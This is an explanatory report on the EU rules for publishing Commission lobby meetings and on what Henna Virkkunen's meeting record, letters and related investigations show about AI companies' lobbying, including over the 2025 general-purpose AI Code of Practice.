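# Henna Virkkunen's published meeting record and AI industry lobbying of the European Commission

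## What a European Commissioner must publish about meetings with lobbyists

Henna Virkkunen is a Finnish politician who has been the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy since December 2024. The Commission is the executive arm of the European Union. It proposes EU laws and oversees their application. Each of its members, called Commissioners, has a policy portfolio and a cabinet, a personal team of political advisers. According to her official profile, the European Commission's *Henna Virkkunen*, her portfolio covers border security, the protection of democracy and digital policy. The digital part includes a strategy for industrial uses of AI, a planned Cloud and AI Development Act, and enforcement of the EU's two main laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

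An AI company with a complaint about European rules has good reason to want a meeting with Virkkunen. She is in charge of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, which includes the AI Office, the supervisor of companies that make the most versatile AI models. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Virkkunen in her mission letter (European Commission, 2024) to assess within a year whether the EU's digital rules suit smaller companies, and to give AI start-ups access to supercomputers. Von der Leyen also told her, like every other Commissioner, to cut reporting duties by at least a quarter, listen to the companies that have to comply with EU law, and hold at least two dialogues a year with those affected. Euronews (2025) reported that Virkkunen pledged little at her confirmation hearing beyond simpler rules and less red tape. Meeting companies is therefore part of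 her job, and a meeting is not in itself a sign of anything improper.

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, whose duties take effect in stages. Some of those duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which can do many different tasks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps these providers comply. On 19 November 2025, the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package to amend the EU's digital laws, with one proposal on the AI Act and another on data, privacy and cybersecurity rules.

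Virkkunen must publish a list of the meetings that she and her cabinet hold with lobbyists, along with minutes. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, have used this record in their criticism of technology lobbying. The list is direct evidence of who got a meeting, and the minutes give some information about what people said there. Neither can establish what changed as a result.

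### What the rule requires

*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* requires commissioners to publish information about their meetings with "interest representatives", the EU's legal term for lobbyists. The term covers people or organisations that try to influence EU policy, law or decisions, including charities and trade unions as well as companies.

Article 2 defines a meeting as an encounter that one of the two sides has organised in order to discuss the making or carrying out of EU policy or law. It makes no difference who asked for it. For every such meeting, Article 4 requires the Commissioner to publish five facts:

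- the date
- the location
- the Commissioner or cabinet members who took part
- the interest representative
- the subject

Article 5 also requires minutes, which repeat the five facts and give the main points and positions from the discussion, plus any conclusions. Under Article 6, all of this must appear on the Commissioner's official website, in a standard format, within two weeks of the meeting. If an adviser in Virkkunen's cabinet met a model developer on 3 March, for example, Virkkunen would have to publish the entry and the minutes by 17 March, even if she had not attended. A count that includes the last two weeks can therefore be too low because some meetings have not yet been published.

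### What changed from the 2014 rules

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014* (2014) already required Commissioners to disclose their meetings. The five facts and the deadline are the same in both texts, but much else is different.

| | 2014 rules | Rules since 1 January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes | No duty to take or publish them | Duty to take and publish them |
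| Type of encounter | "Bilateral" only | Any organised encounter, unless exempt |
| Grounds for withholding an entry | Several, including sensitive commercial information | None in the text |
| Names of individual lobbyists | Public only with their consent | Not public |

The minutes are the biggest change. Before 2025, whether a meeting had a written account was largely a matter of internal guidance, as a journalist's complaint showed. The journalist had asked for documents on more than 100 high-level meetings, and the Commission at first produced no minutes for 15. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s record keeping*, two of the 15 meetings had never happened, six had minutes, and seven had none because nobody had written any. The Commission replied that its 2021 guidance recommended minutes but did not require them, and that other papers documented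 those seven meetings. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found this credible and closed the case in November 2024.

The decision says that minutes must be published but sets no minimum level of detail, so how informative they are depends on whoever writes them. This applies to the minutes that Virkkunen's cabinet has published of a meeting on the Code of Practice. The Good Lobby (2025), a group that campaigns for open policymaking, drew attention to an investigation by the news site Follow the Money, which found that published minutes often contained almost nothing. For some meetings with prominent lobbyists, they consisted of a line about "current affairs" or a paragraph of 25 words. Fuller minutes existed, but the Commission released them only on request and with heavy redactions.

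The 2014 decision lapsed on 6 December 2024, when the new decision entered into force, but the new decision applied only from 1 January 2025. In between, the Commission's code of conduct still required Commissioners to make information on their meetings public. The record for Virkkunen's first month in office should therefore list her meetings, but nobody had to publish minutes.

### What stays out of the record

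Article 3 exempts many kinds of encounters. Several, such as dialogue with churches or meetings with political parties, have little bearing on AI. Others could matter a good deal, although the points below about AI companies are inferred from the wording, not drawn from documented cases.

A Commissioner does not have to publish spontaneous meetings or purely private or social ones. The preamble also excludes public events, on the ground that information about them is already public. If Virkkunen ran into an AI executive in a conference corridor and they talked about the AI Act, she would not have to publish the meeting, but she would if they had arranged it in advance.

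Meetings within a formal administrative procedure under EU law are exempt too. The exemption probably covers a company's meetings with the Commission about an open case against it, such as one under the Digital Services Act.

Foreign governments, including their embassies, are also exempt from the rule. The Commission says it exempts them to protect the EU's international relations, but the exemption does not apply when a government works through a hired intermediary or an office without diplomatic status. This may be the rule's largest gap for AI. If a US official met Virkkunen to press for looser rules for American model developers, the meeting would not appear in her published record, although a developer that met her to make the same case would be named.

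The last relevant exemption covers meetings at which someone makes a submission in response to a direct and specific Commission request for factual information, data or expertise. The 2014 decision contained no such clause. It is hard for outsiders to tell when the exemption applies, because the Commission both makes the request and judges whether the answer amounted to lobbying. The exemption arguably covers a "reality check", a workshop at which officials ask invited organisations how existing rules work in practice. It could also be argued that it doesn't, because a company that explains why a rule is difficult to follow is usually close to proposing a different one.

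The decision does not cover written contact, since a letter or an email is not an encounter. To see correspondence, an outsider normally has to file an access request for unpublished EU documents under Regulation 1049/2001.

Published meeting entries do not name the people who spoke for the company. Article 7 bars the Commission from publishing personal data of individual lobbyists and of its own junior staff. After a dispute over a June 2024 meeting between a Commissioner's cabinet and the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, the Ombudsman had proposed that the Commission ask lobbyists for their consent when somebody requests their names. The Commission refused, saying that this was incompatible with its new rules and that what people say in such meetings counts as the view of their organisation. An entry can therefore show that an AI company met the cabinet, but not whether it sent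 its chief executive or a junior policy officer.

### Officials below the Commissioner

A lobbyist who wants to change the detail of a text may get further with the officials who draft it than with a Commissioner. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024), a companion to the decision on Commissioners, applies almost identical duties to the Commission's managers, from the Secretary-General down to heads of unit. Their lists and minutes go on their departments' websites, so anyone tracking AI meetings has to check DG CONNECT's pages as well as Virkkunen's. Officials below head of unit have no duty to publish, even if they work on AI rules every day.

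According to The Good Lobby (2024), about 1,500 people must publish their meetings, up from roughly 400. Neither decision sets a penalty for omitting a meeting. Euronews (2026) reported that an early 2025 meeting between Commission officials and lobby groups for US liquefied natural gas never appeared in the published data.

### The Transparency Register

The meeting record is separate from the Transparency Register, the EU's database of lobby organisations. The Commissioner's side writes the meeting record, which covers events, while lobbyists fill in the register with information about who they are. *EU Transparency Register* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), written by officials of the three institutions that run the register, describes the system. Companies and trade associations declare what they spend on lobbying, consultancies declare their revenue from each client, and non-commercial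 bodies declare their total budget and sources of funding.

The Transparency Register also displays an organisation's Commission meetings next to the organisation's own declarations. Lobbyists must register before Commissioners, cabinet members and managers will meet them, as the institutions warned in the register's *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024).

Lobbying spending figures appear in the register but not in the meeting record. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the register to calculate that large companies and sector organisations had spent nearly €382 million on EU lobbying in 2025, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025*. The register's figures are also weaker evidence than the meeting record. *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory's slides for journalists, cautions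 that lobbyists declare nearly all of the data themselves, that some of it is implausible and that sanctions are weak. The register's secretariat does run checks, and in 2024 it examined 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries.

### Searching the data

The official lists are on separate pages for each Commissioner and department, so tracking one company's meetings across the Commission is slow. Two free websites combine the lists.

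LobbyFacts, a joint project of the Observatory and LobbyControl, combines the register with the published meetings of Commissioners, cabinets and managers. Users can rank organisations by spending or number of meetings, and look up register entries back to February 2012 that the official site no longer shows. The site's data is copied from the official sources, including their mistakes.

Integrity Watch EU belongs to the Brussels office of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. That office, Transparency International EU, lists Commission project money and free advertising from Google among its support. The site updates daily and has included managers' meetings since April 2025. *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025) explains that the site counts each organisation separately, so a round table with ten companies adds ten to the total. The Commission also stopped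 sorting its meetings by topic in 2024, so users have to search the subject lines. In about the first four months of the new Commission, 492 of 5,813 entries mentioned digital issues, including the AI Act. A search of this kind would miss a meeting about AI that had a vague subject line.

A year later, Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, counted a far larger total of 27,523 meetings between December 2024 and late April 2026, more than in the entire previous five-year term. Much of the increase comes from the new publication duties, so it is weak evidence that lobbying itself has grown. Of the 17,269 registered organisations, 500 accounted for 47% of the meetings, and 16% of meetings involved non-governmental organisations. Kergueno wrote in 2025 that access does not equal impact on legislation.

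### The Observatory and LobbyControl

The two groups behind LobbyFacts do research in order to change policy. One of them, Corporate Europe Observatory, calls itself "a research and campaign group" in *Who we are* and says it sets out to expose and challenge corporations' privileged access to EU policymaking. It refuses money from companies and EU institutions and is funded mainly by foundation grants. In 2024 its larger funders included the Adessium Foundation (€149,000) and George Soros's Open Society Initiative for Europe (€129,570). Reset, whose declared goal is to stop large technology companies from profiting from public harm, gave €70,167.

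LobbyControl is a German non-profit association, founded in 2005 according to its *About Us* page. It campaigns for lobbying transparency, a cap on donations to political parties and strict enforcement of European technology rules. Its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* (2026), gives an income of €2.24 million for 2025. About 84% came from private donors and members. The Schöpflin foundation gave €160,000 and the Olin foundation gave €70,000. LobbyControl accepts no donations from companies.

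Anyone can check the groups' meeting counts against the official lists. Their choice of what to count, and especially their conclusions about influence, deserve caution because the groups have a position in the dispute. The groups also helped bring about the rules that produce the data. According to The Good Lobby, both signed an open letter to von der Leyen in July 2024 asking the Commission to publish the lobby meetings of all officials down to head of unit. The Commission adopted the two decisions five months later.

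## Whom Virkkunen and her cabinet have met since December 2024

The most detailed published breakdown of Virkkunen's meetings covers only her first 100 days, up to 11 March 2025. In *Who's met EU tech chief Henna Virkkunen in her first 100 days?*, Kroet counted 29 meetings that Virkkunen had registered, some with several companies at once, and 96 that her twelve cabinet members and policy experts had registered.

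Several companies on Virkkunen's own meeting list build or sell AI. She met Google in Paris, Amazon and the French model developer Mistral AI in Davos, and Microsoft and IBM around the Munich Security Conference. AI was the main topic of some of her meetings, but probably not all of these. She discussed global cooperation on technology with Microsoft and IBM, for example.

The vast majority of the companies she met in those months were European, however, as one would expect of a Commissioner for "tech sovereignty". They included BMW, the chipmaker Infineon and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. This does not show what the companies wanted, because a European company can dislike the AI Act as much as an American one. Her cabinet mostly met the technology industry, but also carmakers, the financial company Revolut and the online fashion retailer Shein.

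### Totals up to February 2026

The newest count, EUmatrix's *Commission Stakeholder Outreach Index*, lists 304 meetings that Virkkunen attended and 433 that her cabinet held without her from November 2024 to February 2026. Between them they met 580 different organisations. EUmatrix is a research company that sells analysis of EU politics to clients including trade associations, NGOs and governments.

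Together with Kroet's figures, these totals imply that Virkkunen went from about two meetings a week in her first 100 days to more than five a week over the following year. Her cabinet held between six and seven a week in both periods. The comparison is rough because the two counts may treat joint meetings and late entries differently.

The European Commission's website lists Virkkunen's meetings separately from her cabinet's, and her list leaves out almost 60% of the meetings in the EUmatrix total. One adviser, Werner Stengg, took part in 163 of the 433 meetings that the cabinet held without her, and EUmatrix ranks him fourth among all cabinet members for contact with outside organisations. He is probably easier to reach than Virkkunen for a company that wants to discuss digital rules.

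EUmatrix also ranks 26 Commissioners by a score that gives more weight to organisations with large lobbying teams. Each organisation is worth between 1 and 10 points, and those with 50 or more full-time lobbyists get 10. When several attend one meeting, EUmatrix divides each one's points by the square root of the number present, so a round table with 44 equally large organisations counts about 6.6 times as much as a meeting with one of them. Virkkunen comes second by number of meetings and third on this score, just behind the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, and well behind Stéphane Séjourné, who is responsible for industrial strategy. Neither ranking separates AI from the rest of her portfolio.

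There are no published totals, up to late 2026, for the meetings Virkkunen and her cabinet have held with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia or Mistral AI. There are also none for their meetings with the trade associations DigitalEurope and CCIA or with civil society groups.

An earlier report, EUmatrix's *EU Policy Engagement Index* (2025), partially covers lobbying of all Commissioners' cabinets between December 2024 and April 2025. In most policy areas, trade associations were the most active lobbyists of cabinets. On digital policy, cabinets tended to meet individual companies instead, particularly Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. DigitalEurope had more contact with department officials than with cabinets, so counting only meetings with Virkkunen and her cabinet would understate its access.

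Readers can make their own count with Integrity Watch EU's *Commission Meetings*, but the official data behind it contains errors, and some entries come without minutes. The Follow the Money journalist Alexander Fanta (2025) came across an example of each problem:

- Virkkunen met the Tony Blair Institute on 11 December 2024, before the duty to publish minutes began. The minutes of two later meetings with the institute were online by September 2025, but Fanta had to file an access request for those of the first. DG CONNECT extended its deadline, missed the new one and sent documents later.
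- Meta met the cabinet of another Commissioner, Raffaele Fitto, on 6 November 2025. The official data listed the meeting under the name of a solar company, as Fanta pointed out in a separate request. A search for Meta would have missed it.

### The US trip of May 2025

Virkkunen made her first trip to the United States as a Commissioner in the week of 12 May 2025. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in the United States for high-level meetings* lists the announced programme by day of the week. The dates follow from Stanford HAI's *Europe’s AI Future* (2025), which announces her speech at the university on Wednesday 14 May.

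| Date | Announced meetings |
| --- | --- |
| Tuesday 13 May | Chief executive of Salesforce |
| Wednesday 14 May | Chief executives of Apple and Google; senior representatives of Nvidia |
| Thursday 15 May | Chief executive of Anthropic; EU technology start-ups; Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg |
| Friday 16 May | Congressman Jim Jordan and the heads of two US regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission |

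The announcement alone does not prove that the meetings took place, but *EU tech chief urges US cooperation as key decisions near* (Pigman, 2025) confirms two of those with companies. Pigman interviewed Virkkunen in Washington after she had met Zuckerberg and Apple's Tim Cook. The rules required her to publish all the company meetings by the end of May. A year later, *Is Michael McGrath the EU's Big Tech whisperer?* (The Irish Times, 2026), which drew on the meeting logs, mentioned a "blitz of chats with tech executives" in San Francisco, so some of the meetings are probably in the record. Nobody has published a check of the whole programme against the record, and it is unclear whether there is an entry for Anthropic. The Friday meetings would fall under the exemption for foreign governments, and outsiders know of them because the Commission chose to announce them.

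Cook had already talked to Virkkunen by video in March about the Digital Markets Act, according to The Irish Times. Kroet (2025) reported in *Commissioner Virkkunen to meet critics of EU tech rules on US trip* that she spoke to Zuckerberg and met TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, the week before the trip. Zuckerberg had more than AI to discuss with her, because the Commission had fined Meta €200 million in April for breaching the Digital Markets Act.

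Less is known about what people said. A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that Virkkunen was going to explain EU law to its critics. Virkkunen told Pigman afterwards that European rules were the same for all companies and were not trade barriers, and that it was "normal" for Zuckerberg to lobby President Trump against them. Both accounts come from the Commission and cover only its own side. Runci (2025) asked for all papers on the trip in a request made on 31 July 2025, *Virkkunen May US Trip with US Tech leaders and officials*. DG CONNECT sent documents only after its extended deadline of 12 September.

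### Contacts since the trip

After May 2025, the evidence on particular companies comes mostly from news reports and announcements, which tend to cover well-known names. The European Commission's official calendar, *Priekšsēdētājas un komisāru kalendāra ieraksti*, shows that Virkkunen met a board member of the German industrial group Siemens on 10 December 2025. According to BusinessEurope's *The Digital Rulebook at a turning point* (2026), she discussed EU digital rules with the employers' federation's digital economy working group in February 2026.

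Anthropic and OpenAI came up more often in 2026. Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reports that in May a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and was in talks with OpenAI about access to a new model. The spokesperson did not say how many of the meetings involved Virkkunen. In June the White House barred foreigners from using Anthropic's latest models. Virkkunen then said she had raised the ban with the Trump administration and that "we have been speaking with Anthropic", according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

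On 30 June 2026 she had another video call with Cook. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* that they discussed Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt voice assistant, which Apple was keeping off iPhones in the EU because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act. Neither side described any agreement, and the feature remained unavailable there.

Virkkunen's list alone would understate an AI company's access to the Commission, because companies also meet other commissioners. The Irish Times found in May 2026 that Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, had met executives of American technology and AI giants slightly more often than Virkkunen had. His meetings included one with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. McGrath is responsible for data protection and consumer law, but Apple and Meta also complained to him in meetings about digital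 rules in Virkkunen's portfolio. A spokeswoman for Virkkunen replied that she holds "regular talks with the industry". Pouré's access request in *Meetings with Mistral AI* lists the company's 2025 meetings with McGrath, Séjourné and the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva.

### How the wider Commission compares

Three analyses break down meetings by type of organisation, though none does so for Virkkunen. Trindade Pereira's *Who has the Commission had meetings with* used the 5,813 entries that Transparency International EU had collected by 7 April 2025. The Good Lobby (2026) summarised a study by the news service Table.Media of cabinet meetings. Andersen's *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (2026) reported on a Financial Times analysis that also covers the European Parliament.

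| Analysis | Meetings covered | Companies | Trade associations | NGOs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency International EU, in Trindade Pereira | Commissioners, cabinets and managers, December 2024 to 7 April 2025 | Nearly 37% | Almost 30% | 16% |
| Table.Media, in The Good Lobby | Cabinet members in the current Commission, published February 2026 | 40% | 29% | 16% |
| Financial Times, in Andersen | Commission and Parliament, from June 2024, published October 2026 | More than 63% with trade associations | See companies | Not reported |

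Business had about two-thirds of the meetings in each case, partly because there are more business lobbyists. Kergueno found in 2026 that companies and trade associations made up 47% of the organisations in the Transparency Register and NGOs 27%. Business still gets a larger share of meetings than its share of the register, and NGOs get a smaller one. Under the previous Commission, NGOs had 22% of cabinet meetings, according to Table.Media.

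The cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for simplification, held 84% of its meetings with business and 7% with NGOs, far from these averages. Virkkunen's cabinet could differ as much, in either direction, so the averages should not be applied to it.

Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2026) found that, across the Commission, American companies had more meetings with cabinets than companies from any other country, although Airbus had the most of any single company. The study recorded only one meeting with a Chinese company. That number probably depends on where companies are registered, since Virkkunen met the head of TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company.

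The Financial Times estimated that Google had held 302 meetings with the Commission and Parliament since the June 2024 election, Apple 257 and Amazon 239. Each had more than any single European company. Two environmental groups had even more, with 431 for WWF and 410 for Transport & Environment. Frequent meetings do not guarantee success, since environmental groups failed to stop several changes to EU climate policy in this period. The newspaper found errors and gaps in the meeting data.

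The Dutch publication Emerce looked only at Commission meetings, from 2025 to September 2026. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Emerce found American companies averaged 5.5 meetings each and European companies 2.4. OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic were among the seven American companies with the most meetings, alongside companies with much larger lobbying operations, such as Apple and Microsoft. Anthropic's total across the Commission was therefore probably higher than the four or five meetings the spokesperson mentioned in May. This is the best available evidence that specialist AI companies have good access to the Commission, but it covers every department, not only Virkkunen's.

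### The letters that stayed out of the record

The meeting record does not cover written lobbying. The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* gives an unusually complete example of it. The newspaper asked for letters that Meta, Google and Amazon had sent to Virkkunen around the time she took office, and it took about a year to get them.

Meta sent the most critical message. In an email of 20 December 2024, Nick Clegg, then its top lobbyist, told Virkkunen that there was a "growing disconnect" between European leaders' economic hopes for AI and regulators' slow approach. He blamed regulatory delays for Europeans getting AI technology much later than people elsewhere. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, stressed the company's commitment to Europe and its investment of more than €4.5 billion in a data centre in Finland, Virkkunen's home country.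 He also wanted to talk to her about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. In a letter of 11 December on behalf of its chief executive, Andy Jassy, Amazon said it hoped to contribute to Europe's competitiveness and AI development.

Roberto Viola, the most senior official in DG CONNECT, refused the request on 6 May 2025. He argued that the letters contained the companies' positions and that releasing them could "undermine their commercial interests". The Irish Times appealed, and the Commission eventually released copies. A Commission spokesman said that it upheld the highest standards of transparency and released documents in nearly 80% of cases.

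Little in the passages the newspaper quoted looks commercially sensitive. The letters show what three companies told Virkkunen in her first weeks, but not whether she acted on any of it. Only Meta's letter makes a pointed argument about AI regulation.

Other parts of the Commission have been quicker to release similar material. The Irish Times' *Michael McGrath dodged request to sit down with Facebook executive Nick Clegg* (2025) reported in February 2025, based on documents, that Google, TikTok, Meta and Amazon had sought meetings with McGrath. In 2026 the newspaper used an access request to obtain emails that McGrath and Meta's new top lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, had exchanged at the end of January, and published extracts by mid-May. The emails set out Meta's objections to EU rules on replaceable batteries.

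## Lobbying over the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025

When Meta's Nick Clegg complained to Virkkunen about slow regulators in December 2024, AI companies could also object to a specific text, the second draft of the Code of Practice. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code details how providers can do this. Because it is voluntary, companies that disliked a draft could threaten not to sign.

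### How the experts wrote it

In September 2024, the Commission gave thirteen experts the job of drafting the code. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), they chaired four working groups, and the AI Office organised plenary sessions and workshops around them. The experts produced drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, and were supposed to finish by 2 May.

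Estimates of the number of participants vary, probably because they count different things. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* gives about 1,000 participants. *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, from the museum network NEMO, gives more than 1,400 stakeholders. The Observatory reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

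Participants could also comment in writing. The AI Office allowed one response per stakeholder to its survey on the second draft and promised to keep the answers confidential, according to a copy of the survey published by the copyright reform group COMMUNIA (2025). Outsiders therefore could not compare the requests the experts accepted with those they rejected.

The AI Office also invited companies that develop large AI models to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups.

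### The April 2025 investigation

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published on 30 April 2025, argued that Big Tech, which it defined as Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft, had better access to the drafting than others and used that access to weaken the Code. The report's evidence of access is stronger than its evidence of influence.

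| What the groups reported | Their evidence | Connection to Virkkunen's meeting record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers | Quotations from a private meeting with the Commission | Unclear, because the groups do not name the officials |
| Model developers had their own workshops | A reported list of invited companies | None |
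| Other participants had little chance to speak | Interviews, some of them anonymous | None |
| Google and Microsoft asked for the same change | Confidential lobby papers to member states | None |
| Critics objected to the third draft | Letters to Virkkunen | None, because the record leaves out written contact |

The groups cite no meeting with Virkkunen or her cabinet. Apart from the letters, she appears in their investigation mainly as a speaker at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where she promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Almost all of the investigation's evidence therefore comes from outside her meeting record.

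### Who could talk to the experts

Google's figures were correct. The reported list for the developers' workshops had slightly more than 30 names, since 15 US companies made up nearly half of it. The list included OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI as well as Big Tech companies. About 350 other organisations took part in the drafting.

But those organisations had much less opportunity to speak. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, told the Observatory that participants could react to speakers only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but never received one, so she wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies. Insiders said the AI Office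 did not circulate minutes of the developers' workshops, although it had promised to.

Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, held after the third draft. By then, according to van der Geest, officials were saying only minor changes were possible.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was less critical, saying that the process "could be seen as a compromise" because the Commission included civil society, which the AI Act did not require, and gave model developers direct access in return. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism, telling Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had been able to engage "through the same channels".

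Regnier's answer is hard to reconcile with workshops that were open only to model developers. The Commission had a practical reason to hold them, because the developers would have to apply the Code and could refuse to sign it. That justifies talking to the developers about what is feasible, but it doesn't explain why other participants could not read the minutes.

In June, as the experts finished the text, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in this final stage, including bilateral meetings.

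### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The clearest example in the investigation concerns large-scale illegal discrimination, which could result if many employers used the same biased model. The second draft included discrimination in its list of "systemic risks", which providers of the most powerful models had to identify and mitigate. A separate list contained "additional risks for consideration", which were optional.

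Google and Microsoft each sent EU member states a confidential paper on the draft. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to go on the optional list. The experts moved it there in the third draft, so a provider would have to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

The identical wording is strong evidence that the companies coordinated, or at least copied from the same source, such as a trade association. The order of events is consistent with the companies having influenced the Code. However, the papers went to governments, not to the experts writing the Code. The companies may well have made the same request to the experts, but the Observatory does not document it. The Observatory also chose a request that succeeded, and the companies' success rate is unknown without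 the requests that failed.

The experts may also have had a legal reason for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. The conditions in the third draft follow this language closely. Others besides American companies complained that the drafts went too far. Fortune (2025) reported in February that European AI companies had also criticised the second draft, and that it went "substantially beyond the wording of the AI Act". In April, Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) made a legal case that the Code threatened to undermine the Act.

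The same definition also supports the other side's argument, because it includes effects on fundamental rights. In late March, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen to object to the third draft. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes their complaint that assessing and mitigating risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". It counts seven signatories, while the Observatory counts eight current and former members. According to Fortune (2025), the signatories warned that AI providers who "adopt more extreme political positions" could warp European elections.

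Brando Benifei, the first signatory, told Fortune that the political climate might have contributed to the softer draft. The second Trump administration opposed European technology rules, and Vice President JD Vance had attacked them at the Paris summit. In April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. If US government pressure was the cause, Virkkunen's meeting record would be unlikely to show it, because meetings with foreign governments are exempt from publication.

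In an open letter to Virkkunen about the same draft, civil society organisations objected that measures against privacy violations and child sexual abuse material had become voluntary, and that companies building products with the models would be responsible for assessing such risks. The European Writers' Council complained to her privately about a "rushed procedure". Reporters Without Borders left the process and denounced "the exorbitant weight of industry", as De La Feld (2025) reported in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*.

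### Copyright from the second draft to the third

Copyright caused an even bigger fight. In a paper for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope called the code's copyright chapter "make or break" because it concerned the data that developers use to train their models. An anonymous source at a non-profit told the Observatory that technology companies' resistance on other subjects was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

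The companies objected most to two measures in the second draft. One required "copyright due diligence" on datasets that developers obtain from others, and the other required developers to ensure lawful access to protected content. Google and Microsoft argued that these would "reverse the burden of proof", since developers would have to prove compliance instead of rights holders having to prove a violation.

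The second draft's due diligence commitment, as quoted by Fortune, asked only for "reasonable efforts to assess the copyright compliance of third-party datasets". The third draft changed this to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets, so developers would have to find out about a dataset rather than judge whether it was lawful. The Observatory somewhat overstates this change by presenting it as a move from an obligation to a mere effort. According to the Observatory, the experts also replaced a ban on "copyright infringing uses of the model" with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output, and weakened commitments to publish information on how developers respect authors' opt-outs.

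These changes match what the companies wanted and affected several measures at once, so coincidence is less likely than in the discrimination example. They still don't show which arguments persuaded the experts. Rights holders were lobbying too. In May, Björn Ulvaeus, the ABBA member who presides over an international confederation of authors' societies, warned lawmakers in Brussels about "proposals driven by Big Tech".

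### What the minutes of one cabinet meeting add

The best evidence from Virkkunen's own record came after the investigation. In the second half of May 2025, her adviser Werner Stengg met Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *US tech giants ask European Commission for 'simplest possible' AI code* (Kroet, 2025) reported on the published minutes on 30 May, a week after the meeting.

A bare entry, which was all that the pre-2025 rules required, would have shown that six large American companies had reached the cabinet together while the experts were finishing the Code, but not what they wanted. According to the minutes, they had three requests:

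- The Code should be "as simple as possible", to avoid redundant reporting and unnecessary administrative burden.
- Signatories should have enough time to carry out their commitments after publication.
- The Code should not go beyond the scope of the AI Act.

The last request is similar to the complaint in the Google and Microsoft papers, so the minutes support the Observatory's account of what the companies asked for. But the minutes are much less specific than the papers. The passages Kroet quoted attribute everything to the companies as a group, do not mention discrimination or copyright, and include no reply from Stengg.

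The minutes also cannot show that the companies changed the Commission's position. Virkkunen had publicly promised three months earlier to avoid extra burdens, so the companies were partly asking her cabinet for something it already supported.

### The complaint about the contractors

The AI Office had hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The Observatory and LobbyControl found that all three had ties to companies that the Code would cover.

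Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and it won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All of the Big Tech companies were corporate members of CEPS. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and get "input on CEPS research priorities".

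Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings, handled communications and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can affect which arguments the experts notice, but the groups gave no example of a slanted summary.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the groups that such ties do not "necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict of interest. He thought they could still be a political problem, and that it was important to know whether the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before publication, and Wavestone cited its clients' privacy.

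On 4 June 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. They said the Commission had still not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). They argued that the Commission should reject any consultancy with a vested commercial interest, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Commission's tender terms barred "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance".

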